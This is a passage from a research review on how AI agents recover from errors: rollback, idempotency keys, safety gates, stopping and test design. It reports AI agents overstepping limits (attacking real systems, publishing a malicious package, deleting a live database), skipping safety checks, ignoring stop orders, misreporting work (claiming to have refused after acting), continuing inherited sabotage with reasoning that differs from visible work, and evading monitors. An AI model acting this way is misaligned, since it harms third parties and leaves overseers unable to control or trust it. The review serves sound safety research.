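*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, September 2026) describes RIR, a method meant to keep what an agent remembers from earlier attempts separate from its current situation. RIR stores a four-part memory outside the checkpoints: the goal, facts about the environment, milestones from earlier attempts, and the reason the last attempt failed. Information about the current situation comes only from the restored checkpoint.

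RIR also doesn't wait for the agent to notice trouble. A reviewer, which is the same language model with different instructions, inspects the run whenever the agent asks and at intervals in between. If the reviewer lets the run continue, it gives an urgency ρ between 0 and 1, and the next review comes after

L = L_min + (1 − ρ)(L_max − L_min)

steps. With the default limits of 4 and 8, an urgency of 0.5 means a review after six steps. If the reviewer decides to roll back, the model first narrows the search to the part of the run that seems to contain the cause. It then picks the latest checkpoint there at which the obstacle is absent, so as to keep as much good work as possible.

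The researchers compared RIR with five other methods on household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require tools. The table shows each method's average success across the three types of task.

| Model | No recovery method | Best of the five other methods | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.2% | 43.9% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 62.9% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 76.5% |

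Among the alternatives to RIR, using no recovery method worked best with DeepSeek-V3. An earlier rollback method, GA-Rollback, scored only 47.7% with that model, so the ability to roll back can do harm if the agent uses it badly. On the science tasks, GA-Rollback rolled back about three times per task, compared with about once for RIR.

On the science tasks with DeepSeek-V3, rollback alone raised the success rate from 67.9% to 69.4%, and lessons alone raised it to 70.5%. Using both raised it to 76.8%.

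### When the history and the world disagree

Some models become less accurate when their transcripts are full of mistakes, so a builder may be tempted to remove a mistake from the transcript even when it hasn't been corrected in the world. Software that shortens long transcripts can also hide a mistake by accident if its summary lists a failed step as done. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that measured the effect of hiding uncorrected mistakes.

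In the first, an agent filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan, had entered a wrong value. The researchers froze 319 such runs and made four versions of each transcript, all with the wrong value still in the grid. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over, and the researchers scored the next two or three squares that were still empty or wrong.

| Transcript | Squares correct at the end |
|---|---|
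| Unchanged | 50.1% |
| Rewritten so that the agent seems to have entered the correct value | 43.7% |
| Unchanged, plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Unchanged, plus a note that identifies the error and gives the correct value | 65.8% |

The second and fourth versions both contain the correct value. Including it helped when the note described the grid as still wrong, and hurt when the transcript made the grid look right.

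The second experiment varied the world as well. An agent had just written something to a database, in one of 65 tasks involving everyday apps. The researchers either kept the change or removed it, and separately made the database's reply report success or failure. Whole-task success was as follows:

| | Reply reports success | Reply reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The change is in the database | 48.9% | 38.5% |
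| The change is missing | 28.5% | 45.4% |

In both rows, the agents did better when the reply was true. False failure messages also led to duplicates. When the step had added a new record, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again 51% of the time after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The helpful note came as a message from the user, while the rewritten step appeared as the agent's own action, so the models may have responded partly to who seemed to be speaking. The note also gave the correct answer, which a real system may not know, and most of the gain came from the one square it named. In the second experiment, the failure message said no data had changed, which may have encouraged the duplicates. The overall pattern is better supported. In six of eight models, whether replies helped or hurt depended on the state of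 the database, at the study's strict statistical threshold, and AgentRewind did worst when only the transcript was rolled back.

The transcript should describe the world the agent is actually in. If the software restores the world, it should also restore the transcript and add a lesson from the mistake. If the damage remains, the mistake should stay in the transcript, with a note on what is still wrong.

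### A payment that times out

Sometimes the agent itself doesn't know what state the world is in. Suppose an office agent sends a request to pay a supplier $500. The provider makes the payment, but its reply gets lost and the agent sees only a timeout. Wang and colleagues, whose study of long-horizon agents supplied the 95 failed runs discussed earlier, set out two ways to continue:

| | Blind retry | Checking first |
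|---|---|---|
| What the agent does next | Sends the payment request again | Asks the provider for payments on this invoice |
| What the provider does | Pays another $500 | Returns the first payment of $500 |
| Result | The supplier has $1,000 | The agent records the payment and moves on |

A request that times out may still have taken effect, so Wang and colleagues consider a retry safe only if the agent has evidence that the first request failed or the provider can recognize a repeated request.

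Checking works well when only the reply is missing. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on simulated services such as billing and email. When told to perform each action exactly once, the strongest models duplicated an action in only 0.5% of the cases where only the reply was missing.

But the original request may still be on its way when the agent checks. The agent finds no payment and tries again, and then the original request arrives. In these cases the same models produced duplicates 56% of the time. Across all runs that contained a duplicate, agents reported the task as complete 90% of the time.

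Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem, because the agent can't tell a request that will never arrive from one that will arrive late. If the agent never retries, some suppliers won't get paid, but if it retries and the original request arrives after all, the supplier gets paid twice. Waiting solves the problem only if the provider guarantees a maximum delay, and few services publish one. If a provider guaranteed that payments go through within 90 seconds or not at all, and that its list of payments is at most 30 seconds out of date, a check after two minutes would be conclusive.

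### Requests that are safe to repeat

A request is idempotent if sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. "Set the address to 12 Mill Road" is idempotent, while "pay $500" is not. A provider can make payment requests safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a unique label for one intended payment. It carries out the first request with that key and answers any repeat with the original result.

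When Li let the agent attach a key to every action, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining cases, the agent had left the key out of its first request or changed it when retrying. In Li's late-arrival tests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key created a duplicate (*RetryBench*, 2026).

Keys are harder to use with language models because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the model writes each request afresh. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time window. If the agent words the payment reference differently when it retries, or retries in the next window, the key changes and the provider may pay again. Two genuine payments with identical details in one window would also share a key, so the provider would ignore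 the second. It is safer for the harness to create a key when the agent first decides to pay an invoice and attach the same key to every retry. In Li's tests, software that attached the keys raised the share of tasks finished without duplicates to 99%.

The receiving system can sometimes prevent duplicates itself. In *UndoBench* (2026), blind retries after a lost reply created no duplicates in a database task because the database refused a second identical entry. They created duplicates in all 400 trials of five workflows that had neither keys nor database rules against repeats.

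Idempotency keys prevent a second payment, but the agent can't learn from them whether the first one went through. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) shows the difference by crashing an agent's software at chosen moments. The software keeps a lasting ledger, opening an entry for each action before sending the request and closing it afterwards. When the software restarts and finds an open entry, it queries the outside service to find out what happened.

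In 200 tests with crashes or repeated requests, the full system never duplicated an action, while each of three simpler versions did so 117 times. Switching off the check caused no duplicates, but it left the outcome unknown in all 100 crashes that followed a completed action. The full system handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. It also marked an action as complete only after saving evidence, so storage faults left 75 of 100 actions unresolved. These drawbacks may be acceptable for payments but not for looking up the weather.

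### Offsetting what cannot be erased

If the supplier has already received $1,000, the agent needs a compensating action, such as a refund. A refund request should specify which payment to reverse. The agent can safely repeat "refund payment 812" if the provider refunds each payment only once, but repeating "send back $500" could return the money twice.

A builder can plan compensation in advance with a saga, a pattern from 1980s database research that pairs each step of a long job with an action that offsets it. If an agent books a flight and a hotel and then finds that the conference is full, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight. Even if both cancellations succeed, there may be fees. In Li's tests, a refunded double charge still counts as a duplicate because the customer was charged twice.

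Delaying an action is often better than offsetting it. Wang and colleagues describe a system called Cordon that holds outgoing actions in a queue until it has checked their combined effect. An office agent could prepare all forty invoice payments this way and release none until a program had compared the amounts with the right column. Delaying actions doesn't work when a later step needs the result of an earlier one, such as a booking number.

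### What a rollback cannot reach

AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace. If the agent saves a checkpoint, pays a supplier and then rolls back because of an unrelated mistake, the supplier still has the money, but the transcript no longer shows the payment. The rollback tool thus creates the mismatch that Pakhomov and colleagues studied. The agent may then pay again, unless its note mentions the payment. Wang and colleagues cite a demonstration of double payment in existing agent frameworks. To prevent double payment, the harness should keep its record of outside actions separate from the checkpoints and show that record to the agent after every rollback.

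Restoring the agent also doesn't help if the same plan leads it back to the same mistake. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent's own state to just before the original fault would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated it. They didn't rerun the agents to check these judgments. A written lesson might prevent some of these 56 failures, but only if it identifies the bad plan. In 34 of the 95 runs there was some response to the error, usually a new plan or a retry, but none fully removed it. Hardly any of the runs changed an outside system, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a failure involves payments or messages that a rollback can't undo.

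### Detours that drop a safety check

An agent can also do damage by recovering too eagerly. Suppose an agent has to scan a report for confidential information before uploading it, and the scanner stops working. The agent finds another upload tool and sends the report without a scan. It has recovered from the broken tool and finished the task, but it has skipped the check that protected confidential information.

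Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, tested seven models on twelve tasks. Each task required a protective step, such as copying a file before changing it, scanning a file before an upload or checking access before a database query. When the researchers made the protective tool fail, agents dropped the protection in 41 of 249 runs. When they made tools fail at random, agents dropped it in 9 of 247. In 39 of these 50 cases the agent still completed its task, so a test that checked only the result would have counted these runs as successes.

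Even when every tool worked, agents skipped a required protection in 84 of 251 runs. In another experiment, agents went ahead in 68 runs after a trustworthy check had shown them that the protection was missing. Better error messages are therefore unlikely to be enough.

The researchers' defence, ARGUS, takes the decision away from the agent:

1. The builder writes down what must be true before each sensitive action, without specifying which tool to use. Before an upload, for example, a scan must have approved this exact version of the file for this destination.
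2. If a tool fails, the requirement stays in force. The agent may propose another route, which ARGUS tries out on a copy of the environment. Copying a file before editing it passes, but copying it afterwards doesn't, because the original is already gone.
3. Just before each real action, ARGUS checks the requirement again. If the file has changed since the scan, the upload can't go ahead.

In a separate experiment with four models, agents lost protection 97 times in 288 runs without a defence and never in 576 runs with one. A gate in front of every sensitive action should achieve this, but the result doesn't extend to tools that bypass the gate or to unwritten requirements.

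When the protective tool failed, GPT-4o mini completed 26% of its tasks if ARGUS only blocked unsafe actions, and 64% if ARGUS also explained what was missing and how to supply it. DeepSeek Flash completed 78% and 100%, respectively. Trying out whole plans in advance seems to have contributed little, since agents executed only 21 approved plans in the experiment. A builder could therefore start with the final gate and explanatory messages, and add the plan checker later.

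### Backups and permissions

Some of the protective steps in those tests were backups, so an agent that takes a detour can also remove its own means of recovery. The harness can avoid this risk by making backups automatically and storing them where the agent can't delete them.

A well-known deletion shows how much can depend on being able to undo an agent's actions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a live database, although he had told it to make no changes. By Lemkin's account, the agent then said that a rollback couldn't bring the data back, but he tried one anyway and it restored the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible and that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

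The instruction to change nothing failed because the agent still had permission to delete. The data survived because a backup existed, but the agent's wrong answer could have led a less persistent user to give up on recovering it. A builder can give the agent a command that lists the available backups, so it doesn't have to guess what it can restore. The builder can also test restoring from a backup before the agent starts work.

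## Getting agents to abandon a harmful plan they have begun

An agent with good backups and a working undo command can still keep going when it should stop. Suppose a company asks an agent to delete old test accounts from its customer database. After 200 deletions, the agent finds an account that made a payment yesterday. Some of the "test" accounts evidently belong to real customers, so finishing the task would make things worse.

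There are several ways to save the remaining customers. The agent, or software that checks its actions, could notice that the next deletion isn't what the company wanted. The agent could conclude from the payment that the whole task has gone wrong and abandon it. Or an employee could order the agent to stop, and the agent would only have to obey. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, and an agent can have one without the others.

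### Noticing an off-task action

In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They call an action aligned if it serves the user's instruction and not somebody else's, has no unauthorized or unwanted consequences, and could reasonably help with the task. A clumsy or unsuccessful action can still be aligned.

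The researchers had people label 2,264 actions from 558 trajectories. Of the 1,000 actions labeled misaligned, 562 followed an attacker's instructions hidden on the screen, 210 did harm without any attacker, and 228 were harmless but irrelevant. Harmful mistakes are rare in ordinary runs, so the researchers created more by having an agent carry out an unwanted task, such as deleting a file, and inserting those steps into a normal run.

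Their guardrail, DeAction, checks each action before it takes effect:

1. A language model makes a quick check and approves any action that is plainly a normal step in the task.
2. If there is doubt, the model looks for planted instructions on the screen, works out what the action would do, predicts the consequences and compares them with the user's request.
3. If the action seems misaligned, DeAction explains why and the agent proposes another. In the live tests, this could happen up to three times.

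DeAction's best configuration caught 76.8% of the misaligned actions, and 89.9% of its warnings were correct. Two earlier methods were often correct in only about half of their warnings.

DeAction's warnings would be less reliable in everyday use, where misaligned actions are probably much rarer than the 44% in the test set. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the acceptable actions. If only 2 in every 100 actions were misaligned, it would correctly flag about 1.5 and wrongly flag about 6.7, so roughly four in five warnings would be false.

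False alarms matter less when the agent can respond by explaining itself or trying another action. In live tests, DeAction cut successful attacks on an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 60% to 6% and raised the share of user tasks completed under attack from 44% to 76%. On tasks without attacks, that agent's success rate fell from 42.9% to 40.7%, while two other agents improved. Across all the live tests, DeAction flagged an average of 16% of steps, and the agent corrected 78% of those. Checking took about a quarter of the running time.

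Ning and colleagues found it easier to detect obedience to an attacker than the agent's own mistakes. DeAction also tries to return the agent to its task, which doesn't help if the task itself is harmful. Each deletion in the customer database is what the company literally asked for, so a checker would have to predict the harm to real customers. If it did, no revised deletion would be acceptable.

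### Knowing when to give up a task

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents know when not to act. It has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair, but the other has a single change that makes going ahead wrong, such as a missing tool or two contradictory records. The agent must then refuse or ask for clarification, and stopping without an explanation doesn't count.

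An agent scores on a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. If an agent ignores the details and acts with probability p, it gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is never more than 25%.

| Model | Acts when it should | Abstains when it should | Gets both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
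| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The top two models have almost the same overall score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro more often goes ahead when it shouldn't, and Opus 4.7 more often fails to act when it should. Opus 4.7's 23.5% rate of failing to act includes ordinary mistakes as well as needless stops, so it is an upper limit on how often the model stopped needlessly.

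Being good at tasks doesn't seem to make a model good at abstaining. If the two abilities were unrelated, the average model would get both versions right about 48% of the time (0.806 × 0.591), which is close to the actual figure of 45.7%.

In 97 of the pairs, the reason to stop appears only after the agent has begun work. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent went ahead after receiving a tool output that contained the reason. Agents did worst on contradictory evidence, where they got only 28% of pairs fully correct. They weren't noticeably more careful when a task would change something. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of such tasks and on 61.8% of tasks that only involved providing information.

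Agents abstained properly in 59.9% of runs across all the tasks that called for it. In 19.7% of runs they carried on. In another 17.8% they took no harmful action but didn't tell the user they were holding back. The remaining 2.6% are the most worrying, because the agent took the action and then claimed to have refused. Seven models given contradictory instructions for rebooking a flight cancelled the existing booking before they noticed the contradiction.

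The test's main limitation for a builder interested in recovery is that it gives credit for stopping before the critical action but none for repairing damage afterwards. Each model also attempted each task only once.

### Obeying an order to stop

Stopping should be easier for an agent when it is ordered to, because someone else has already made the judgement. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) gave agents the harmless job of checking a server's disk space, memory and running programs. After the first or second command, the agent received a notice to stop, issue no more commands and report what it had done. The notice appeared either at the end of a command's output or as a message in the conversation.

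GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never stopped in 40 trials. They never mentioned the notice when it was in the command output. When it was a message, they acknowledged it all 20 times but still finished the job, typically running two or three more commands.

Other models behaved differently in a repeat of the experiment with the notice in the command output. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials and GPT-4o mini in none. These are old models, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the difference between the two shows that a builder has to test each model.

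The timing of the notice also seems to matter. When a notice forbade automated access at login, before any work had begun, GPT-4o mini withdrew in all 20 trials and GPT-4o in 15. No agent withdrew in 176 trials with a milder notice, which only advised caution or asked them to slow down, so needless withdrawal wasn't a problem.

An agent may have good reason to ignore orders in command output, since an attacker would plant instructions there too. If it has been trained to resist such attacks, it might mistake a genuine order to halt for one. An operator should therefore send the order through a channel that outsiders can't write to.

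An order to halt shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Munirathinam tested a program that scans every tool result for the halt notice and ends the agent's loop when it finds one. The program stopped all 120 runs across six models, while the same models stopped by themselves in only 28 of 120. It stopped none of the 60 runs that contained no notice. Because the program is designed to end the loop whenever it finds the notice, the perfect stopping rate mainly confirms that the software works.

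Munirathinam's written standard for such notices lets an agent take the minimal step needed to leave things safe before stopping, although the notice itself doesn't include this permission. The program cuts the agent off immediately, so for jobs that are dangerous to interrupt, such as moving money between accounts, the harness needs its own routine for reaching a safe state before it ends the run.

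### Inheriting somebody else's sabotage

In all the tests so far, the agent starts with an acceptable goal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, by contrast studied agents whose history already contains deliberate wrongdoing. Its *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026) casts the model as a research agent inside an AI company. A separate model first writes a realistic trajectory in which the agent reasons about sabotaging safety research and begins to do it. The researchers cut this trajectory at various points and give it to the tested model as its own earlier work. This is a form of prefilling, the technique used to test whether models turn back during a harmful answer.

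Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When the inherited history included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning and visible work differed in 65% of cases. Typically it reasoned about sabotage but presented the work as harmless. For Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the reasoning and visible work differed in 5–8% of such cases. None of the four models sabotaged research when they started with a clean history.

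These rates matter to a company where one model takes over another's work, because a model that inherits sabotage should report it and repair the damage. A model might do neither even if it doesn't actively continue the sabotage, so a rate of 0% doesn't mean that Opus 4.7 always repaired the damage.

The test can't show how often a model would begin sabotage, or whether it would abandon a plan of its own. A model that devised a harmful plan presumably had some tendency to pursue it, which a model handed the same plan may lack. Ideally, the researchers would have used histories in which the tested model had begun the sabotage itself, but they found none.

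The model may also recognize that it didn't write the history. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 similar histories of misconduct and then asked whether it had written the earlier messages. In 88% of cases, it said it hadn't. If a model refuses to continue because it thinks somebody else wrote the plan, the test will overstate its willingness to abandon its own plans.

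But the 88% doesn't reliably measure recognition, because the researchers had no examples of serious misconduct by Opus 4.5 itself, and a model that disowned all bad behaviour would get the same score. Opus 4.6 showed a similar tendency when given records of bug-fixing work, disowning nearly everything, including most of its own successful attempts. Some of the clues were also accidental. The testing software had left hidden formatting tags in messages from GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.5 mentioned them as a reason for thinking the text wasn't its own.

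Wang and colleagues avoided these problems in a separate experiment with harmless preferences. They chose questions that a model always answered the same way, such as whether it prefers independent or blockbuster games, and inserted text arguing for the other choice. Opus 4.5 detected 9–35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never misidentified its own unaltered text as inserted. It also often returned to its usual answer without identifying the insertion. A model can therefore abandon an inherited plan without recognizing that someone else wrote it.

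In the full report on the sabotage test, Kirk, Souly and colleagues found little sign that any of the four models recognized that the histories were not their own. But they found that Opus 4.7 was notably more likely than the others to say, unprompted, that it might be in a test. Its 0% result may therefore partly reflect the model behaving well because it suspected it was being tested.

### Four attacks on real systems

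There is less evidence about agents that have begun harmful plans of their own. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Their instructions also didn't specify which systems they were allowed to attack.

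| Model | How the exercise went wrong | What the model did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It reached the real internet early on | Published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it | The session timed out |
| An internal research model | The practice machine shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an outside system | The model recognized a real company and stopped |
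| Claude Opus 4.7 | It couldn't find the hidden text | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable | Tried to abort, then broke into an outside system and read somebody's personal information | The model used up its token budget |

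The Opus 4.7 incident involved four runs, and the table describes the most aggressive. Only the research model ended its attack by choice.

In July, Anthropic reported that the models had apparently believed the real systems were part of a simulation. It now considers that explanation too generous, at least for Mythos 5. During the incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, and it clearly identified evidence of a real system in only 1% of its actions. But when researchers showed each piece of tool output separately to fresh copies of the model, the copies classified 79% of it as evidence of a real system. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing.

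### How likely was the research model to stop?

The research model's decision to stop might have been luck. To check, Anthropic used resampling, which means running the model again many times from one point in a recorded trajectory. Each new run started where the model had recognized the company and continued for up to ten actions. The model backed off in only 5.5% of these runs.

A real run would continue past ten actions, so the model would have more chances to stop. Suppose it continues for ten such windows, or 100 actions, and each window has a 5.5% chance of a stop, whatever happened before. The chance of stopping at some point is

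1 − (1 − 0.055)¹⁰ ≈ 43%.

That still leaves a 57% chance that the attack goes on for another 100 actions.

The real chance could be much lower, because a model that decides to continue in one window may be more likely to do so in the next. In the extreme case, 5.5% of runs stop in the first window and the rest never stop, so the chance after ten windows is still 5.5%. In a less extreme case, 11% of runs have a 50% chance of stopping in each window and the rest never stop. The chance of stopping is then 5.5% in the first window, but only about 11% after ten. Anthropic doesn't know how strongly the decisions are correlated. Longer resampled runs would help settle this, but another model has to simulate the replies from outside systems, and those may become less realistic over time.

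How often the research model stopped also depended on whether it concluded that its target was real. When the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one, the model never backed off. When they started its reasoning with a sentence stating that the situation was real, it backed off every time. It never did so when the sentence stated that the situation was simulated, and did so 14% of the time when the sentence was neutral. The model would back off if it concluded that the company was real, but it rarely reached that conclusion.

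Mythos 5 was harder to deter. Just before it committed to publishing the package, the researchers added evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model mentioned that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took the next step towards the attack about 45% of the time with or without the evidence. A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing there, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead.

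### Momentum

Mythos 5's own recent actions seem to have made it more likely to continue a harmful plan. The researchers resampled runs from points near its harmful actions and added a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The table shows how often the model stopped, by the number of turns it had taken since reading the message.

| Turns since the reminder | Runs that stopped |
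|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The researchers call this a momentum effect and saw it in both the research model and Opus 4.7. It suggests that decisions to continue are correlated, which would put the research model's chance of stopping within 100 actions below 43%. It also means that a rule given at the start of a long run may have little effect hundreds of turns later. A harness could repeat the rule right before each sensitive action, but nobody has shown that a reminder still works after the model has seen it many times.

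Blocking actions outright worked better on some models than on others. Anthropic checked how many actions would have been blocked by a classifier from its coding product that stops dangerous actions and tells the model why. The classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the research model's. In a small number of resampled runs, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after being blocked, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again.

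A model's explanations can also mislead the software that checks it. An Anthropic monitor that reviews runs afterwards flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about half when it couldn't. But removing the reasoning doesn't always help. The same monitor caught the research model only because that model had written about the harm it was doing.

### Real or authorized

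Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part, because the name matched and the site was reachable from the exercise. When the researchers asked whether it had authorization, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had authorized it, it always answered that no one had.

The researchers resampled runs from this incident with different additions to the transcript:

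| Addition | Runs that accessed the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Evidence that access was unauthorized made a large difference, but evidence that the company was real made almost none, because the model already believed it was. After the company's notice, nearly all of the remaining access was limited to reading pages or data. Opus 4.7 often heeded a notice in a tool's output, unlike the two OpenAI models in Munirathinam's experiment.

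The right warning therefore depends on the model's mistake. A warning that a website is real would have stopped the research model, but it gives Opus 4.7 no new information. A builder who doesn't know which mistake to expect can cover both by listing the permitted systems and stating that everything else is real and off limits. The harness should also enforce the list, since Mythos 5 often ignored a reminder within a few turns.

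### Giving the agent a way out

Both the research model and the early Opus 4.6 began to go wrong after their practice targets became unreachable. This made their tasks impossible, but the exercise continued.

In another resampling experiment, Anthropic changed the research model's instructions so that it could end the run without penalty, using a command and a valid reason, if a failure in the environment made the task impossible. The model quit in every run within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When the researchers started from a later point, where the model was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. Offering an exit seems to work best before the model has found another way to continue.

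The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the command from that of the instructions, which also told the model that environments can fail and that quitting was acceptable. And since the target really was gone, the experiment can't show how often the same offer would lead a model to quit a difficult task it could have finished.

The early version of Opus 4.6 did have a command for aborting. After accidentally cutting off its target, it correctly concluded that the task was impossible and used the command, but nothing happened because of an error in the harness. It tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it looked for other ways to reach the target and eventually broke into an outside system without ever questioning whether it was allowed to.

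Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than the others, largely because the model tried to stop. That counts in the model's favour, but the failure to exit didn't force it to attack anybody. An agent that can't end its run can still stop acting and report the problem. The easiest precaution for the builder is to test the abort command before every long run. If an attempt to abort fails, the harness should also suspend the agent's tools and alert a person.

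### Replaying the incidents with newer models

Anthropic also had newer models continue the transcripts from just before the original model took a harmful step. The figures below show roughly how often each model declined to proceed on its next turn.

| Model taking the next turn | Mythos 5 transcript | Research model transcript | Opus 4.7 transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 23% | Near 0% | 17% |
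| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

Mythos 5.1 did much better than the original model on all three transcripts. Opus 5 did better on two but slightly worse on the research model's transcript. When the researchers started from the point where the research model had recognized the company, Mythos 5.1 backed off within ten actions only about 14% of the time, and Opus 5 never did.

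The newer models were continuing an attack they hadn't started, so the comparison has the same weakness as the AISI test. They may have been more likely to reject the plan because it wasn't theirs, or less likely to stop because the history already contained so many harmful actions.

To avoid inherited histories, Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents and ran each model from the beginning. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. Another model was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in a fixed test. The finding that Mythos 5 did worst is more reliable than any single percentage.

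### Training agents to accept failure

Anthropic's models do much of their practice in simulated settings, where trying one more approach often earns a reward and reckless actions hurt nobody. Some of these exercises had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. Models sometimes then invented data or reset other people's passwords, and justified it by noting that the website was fake.

Anthropic trains models to accept failure by making an ordinary task impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarding the model only if it gives up without trying to get around the obstacle. A few such exercises existed when the company trained Mythos 5, but staff worried that they made the model lazy. The company trained one version with the exercises and one without, and also penalized the second for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version more useful, and it became Mythos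 5. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

A later experiment supports that view. The researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through training and trained it further on a wider range of these exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the copy averaged 5.2 before the extra exercises and 2.8 after them, while the finished Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. The test measured how models reason their way past rules, not how often they abandon a harmful plan.

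The worry about laziness remains reasonable, because a model rewarded for giving up on impossible tasks may start giving up on difficult ones. Paired tasks like those in AgentAbstain could help prevent this. For the agent deleting test accounts, one task would contain only genuine test accounts, and the agent would be rewarded for finishing. The other would be identical except for a recent payment on the 201st account, and the agent would be rewarded for stopping there, reporting the problem and checking the 200 accounts it had already deleted.

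## Designing a test of recovery

The number of tasks the customer-support agent finishes is a poor measure of whether training has taught it to repair its mistakes. If it goes wrong in only three of 100 tasks, the count gives almost no information about recovery. Even if it goes wrong in thirty, it may finish many of those tasks without repairing the mistake, such as a wrong address left on account 4127.

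A check of the final answer may pass an agent that blindly repeats a payment and fail one that stops safely. *UndoBench*, a set of 36 office workflows, therefore has two checks. One compares the final state of each system with what the task required, and the other searches a log of the agent's changes for duplicates and omissions. The log would show a second payment even if the invoice is correctly marked as paid.

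In *How GUI Agents Fail*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) introduce GraceBench, a test of agents that operate real Android phones. They recorded 1,294 successful runs, of which 51.24% contained at least one wrong turn or repetitive loop. Measuring only success would miss these errors, and it can miss changes in robots' behavior too. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) found that disturbances can change how a robot moves even when it still completes its task.

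### Where the errors come from

A tester can inject a fault from outside, script a mistake on the agent's behalf, or wait for the agent to make its own.

Injected faults are easy to produce, and the tester controls their timing, which strongly affects recovery. In UndoBench, two commercial models that simply retried after a fault recovered 78.44% of the time if the fault came before the service had changed anything, but only 21.48% of the time if the service had made the change and its reply was lost. A test with only one kind of timing would have given a misleading picture of these agents. However, injected faults don't test whether an agent can recover from its own misunderstandings. An agent that receives a timeout hasn't misread anything, and the error message indicates that something is wrong.

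A tester can script a mistake by writing a bad step into the agent's history or having a person act it out. This covers rare errors, but only those that somebody thinks of, as with mistakes staged for training. The agent may also treat the mistake as somebody else's, which was the main weakness of the tests in which models continued a transcript of sabotage.

The agent's own errors are the most realistic, and *SecondChance* (2026), for example, inserts no errors. But a good agent makes few errors, and choosing which ones to keep can bias the test. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected failures from several robot policies and restarted every policy from the same points. On one set of simulated tasks, policies recovered from their own failures 15–20% of the time, while other policies recovered from the same failures 58–70% of the time.

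Part of that gap comes from how the situations were selected. The test included a situation only if the policy that produced it went on to fail, so that policy starts at a disadvantage. The researchers also dropped any situation from which four reference policies together succeeded in fewer than 2 of 20 trials. If the original policy nearly always fails, the required successes have to come from the others. A fairer comparison would use failures from every agent in equal numbers and report each agent's results on its own failures separately.

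### Starting every agent from the same state

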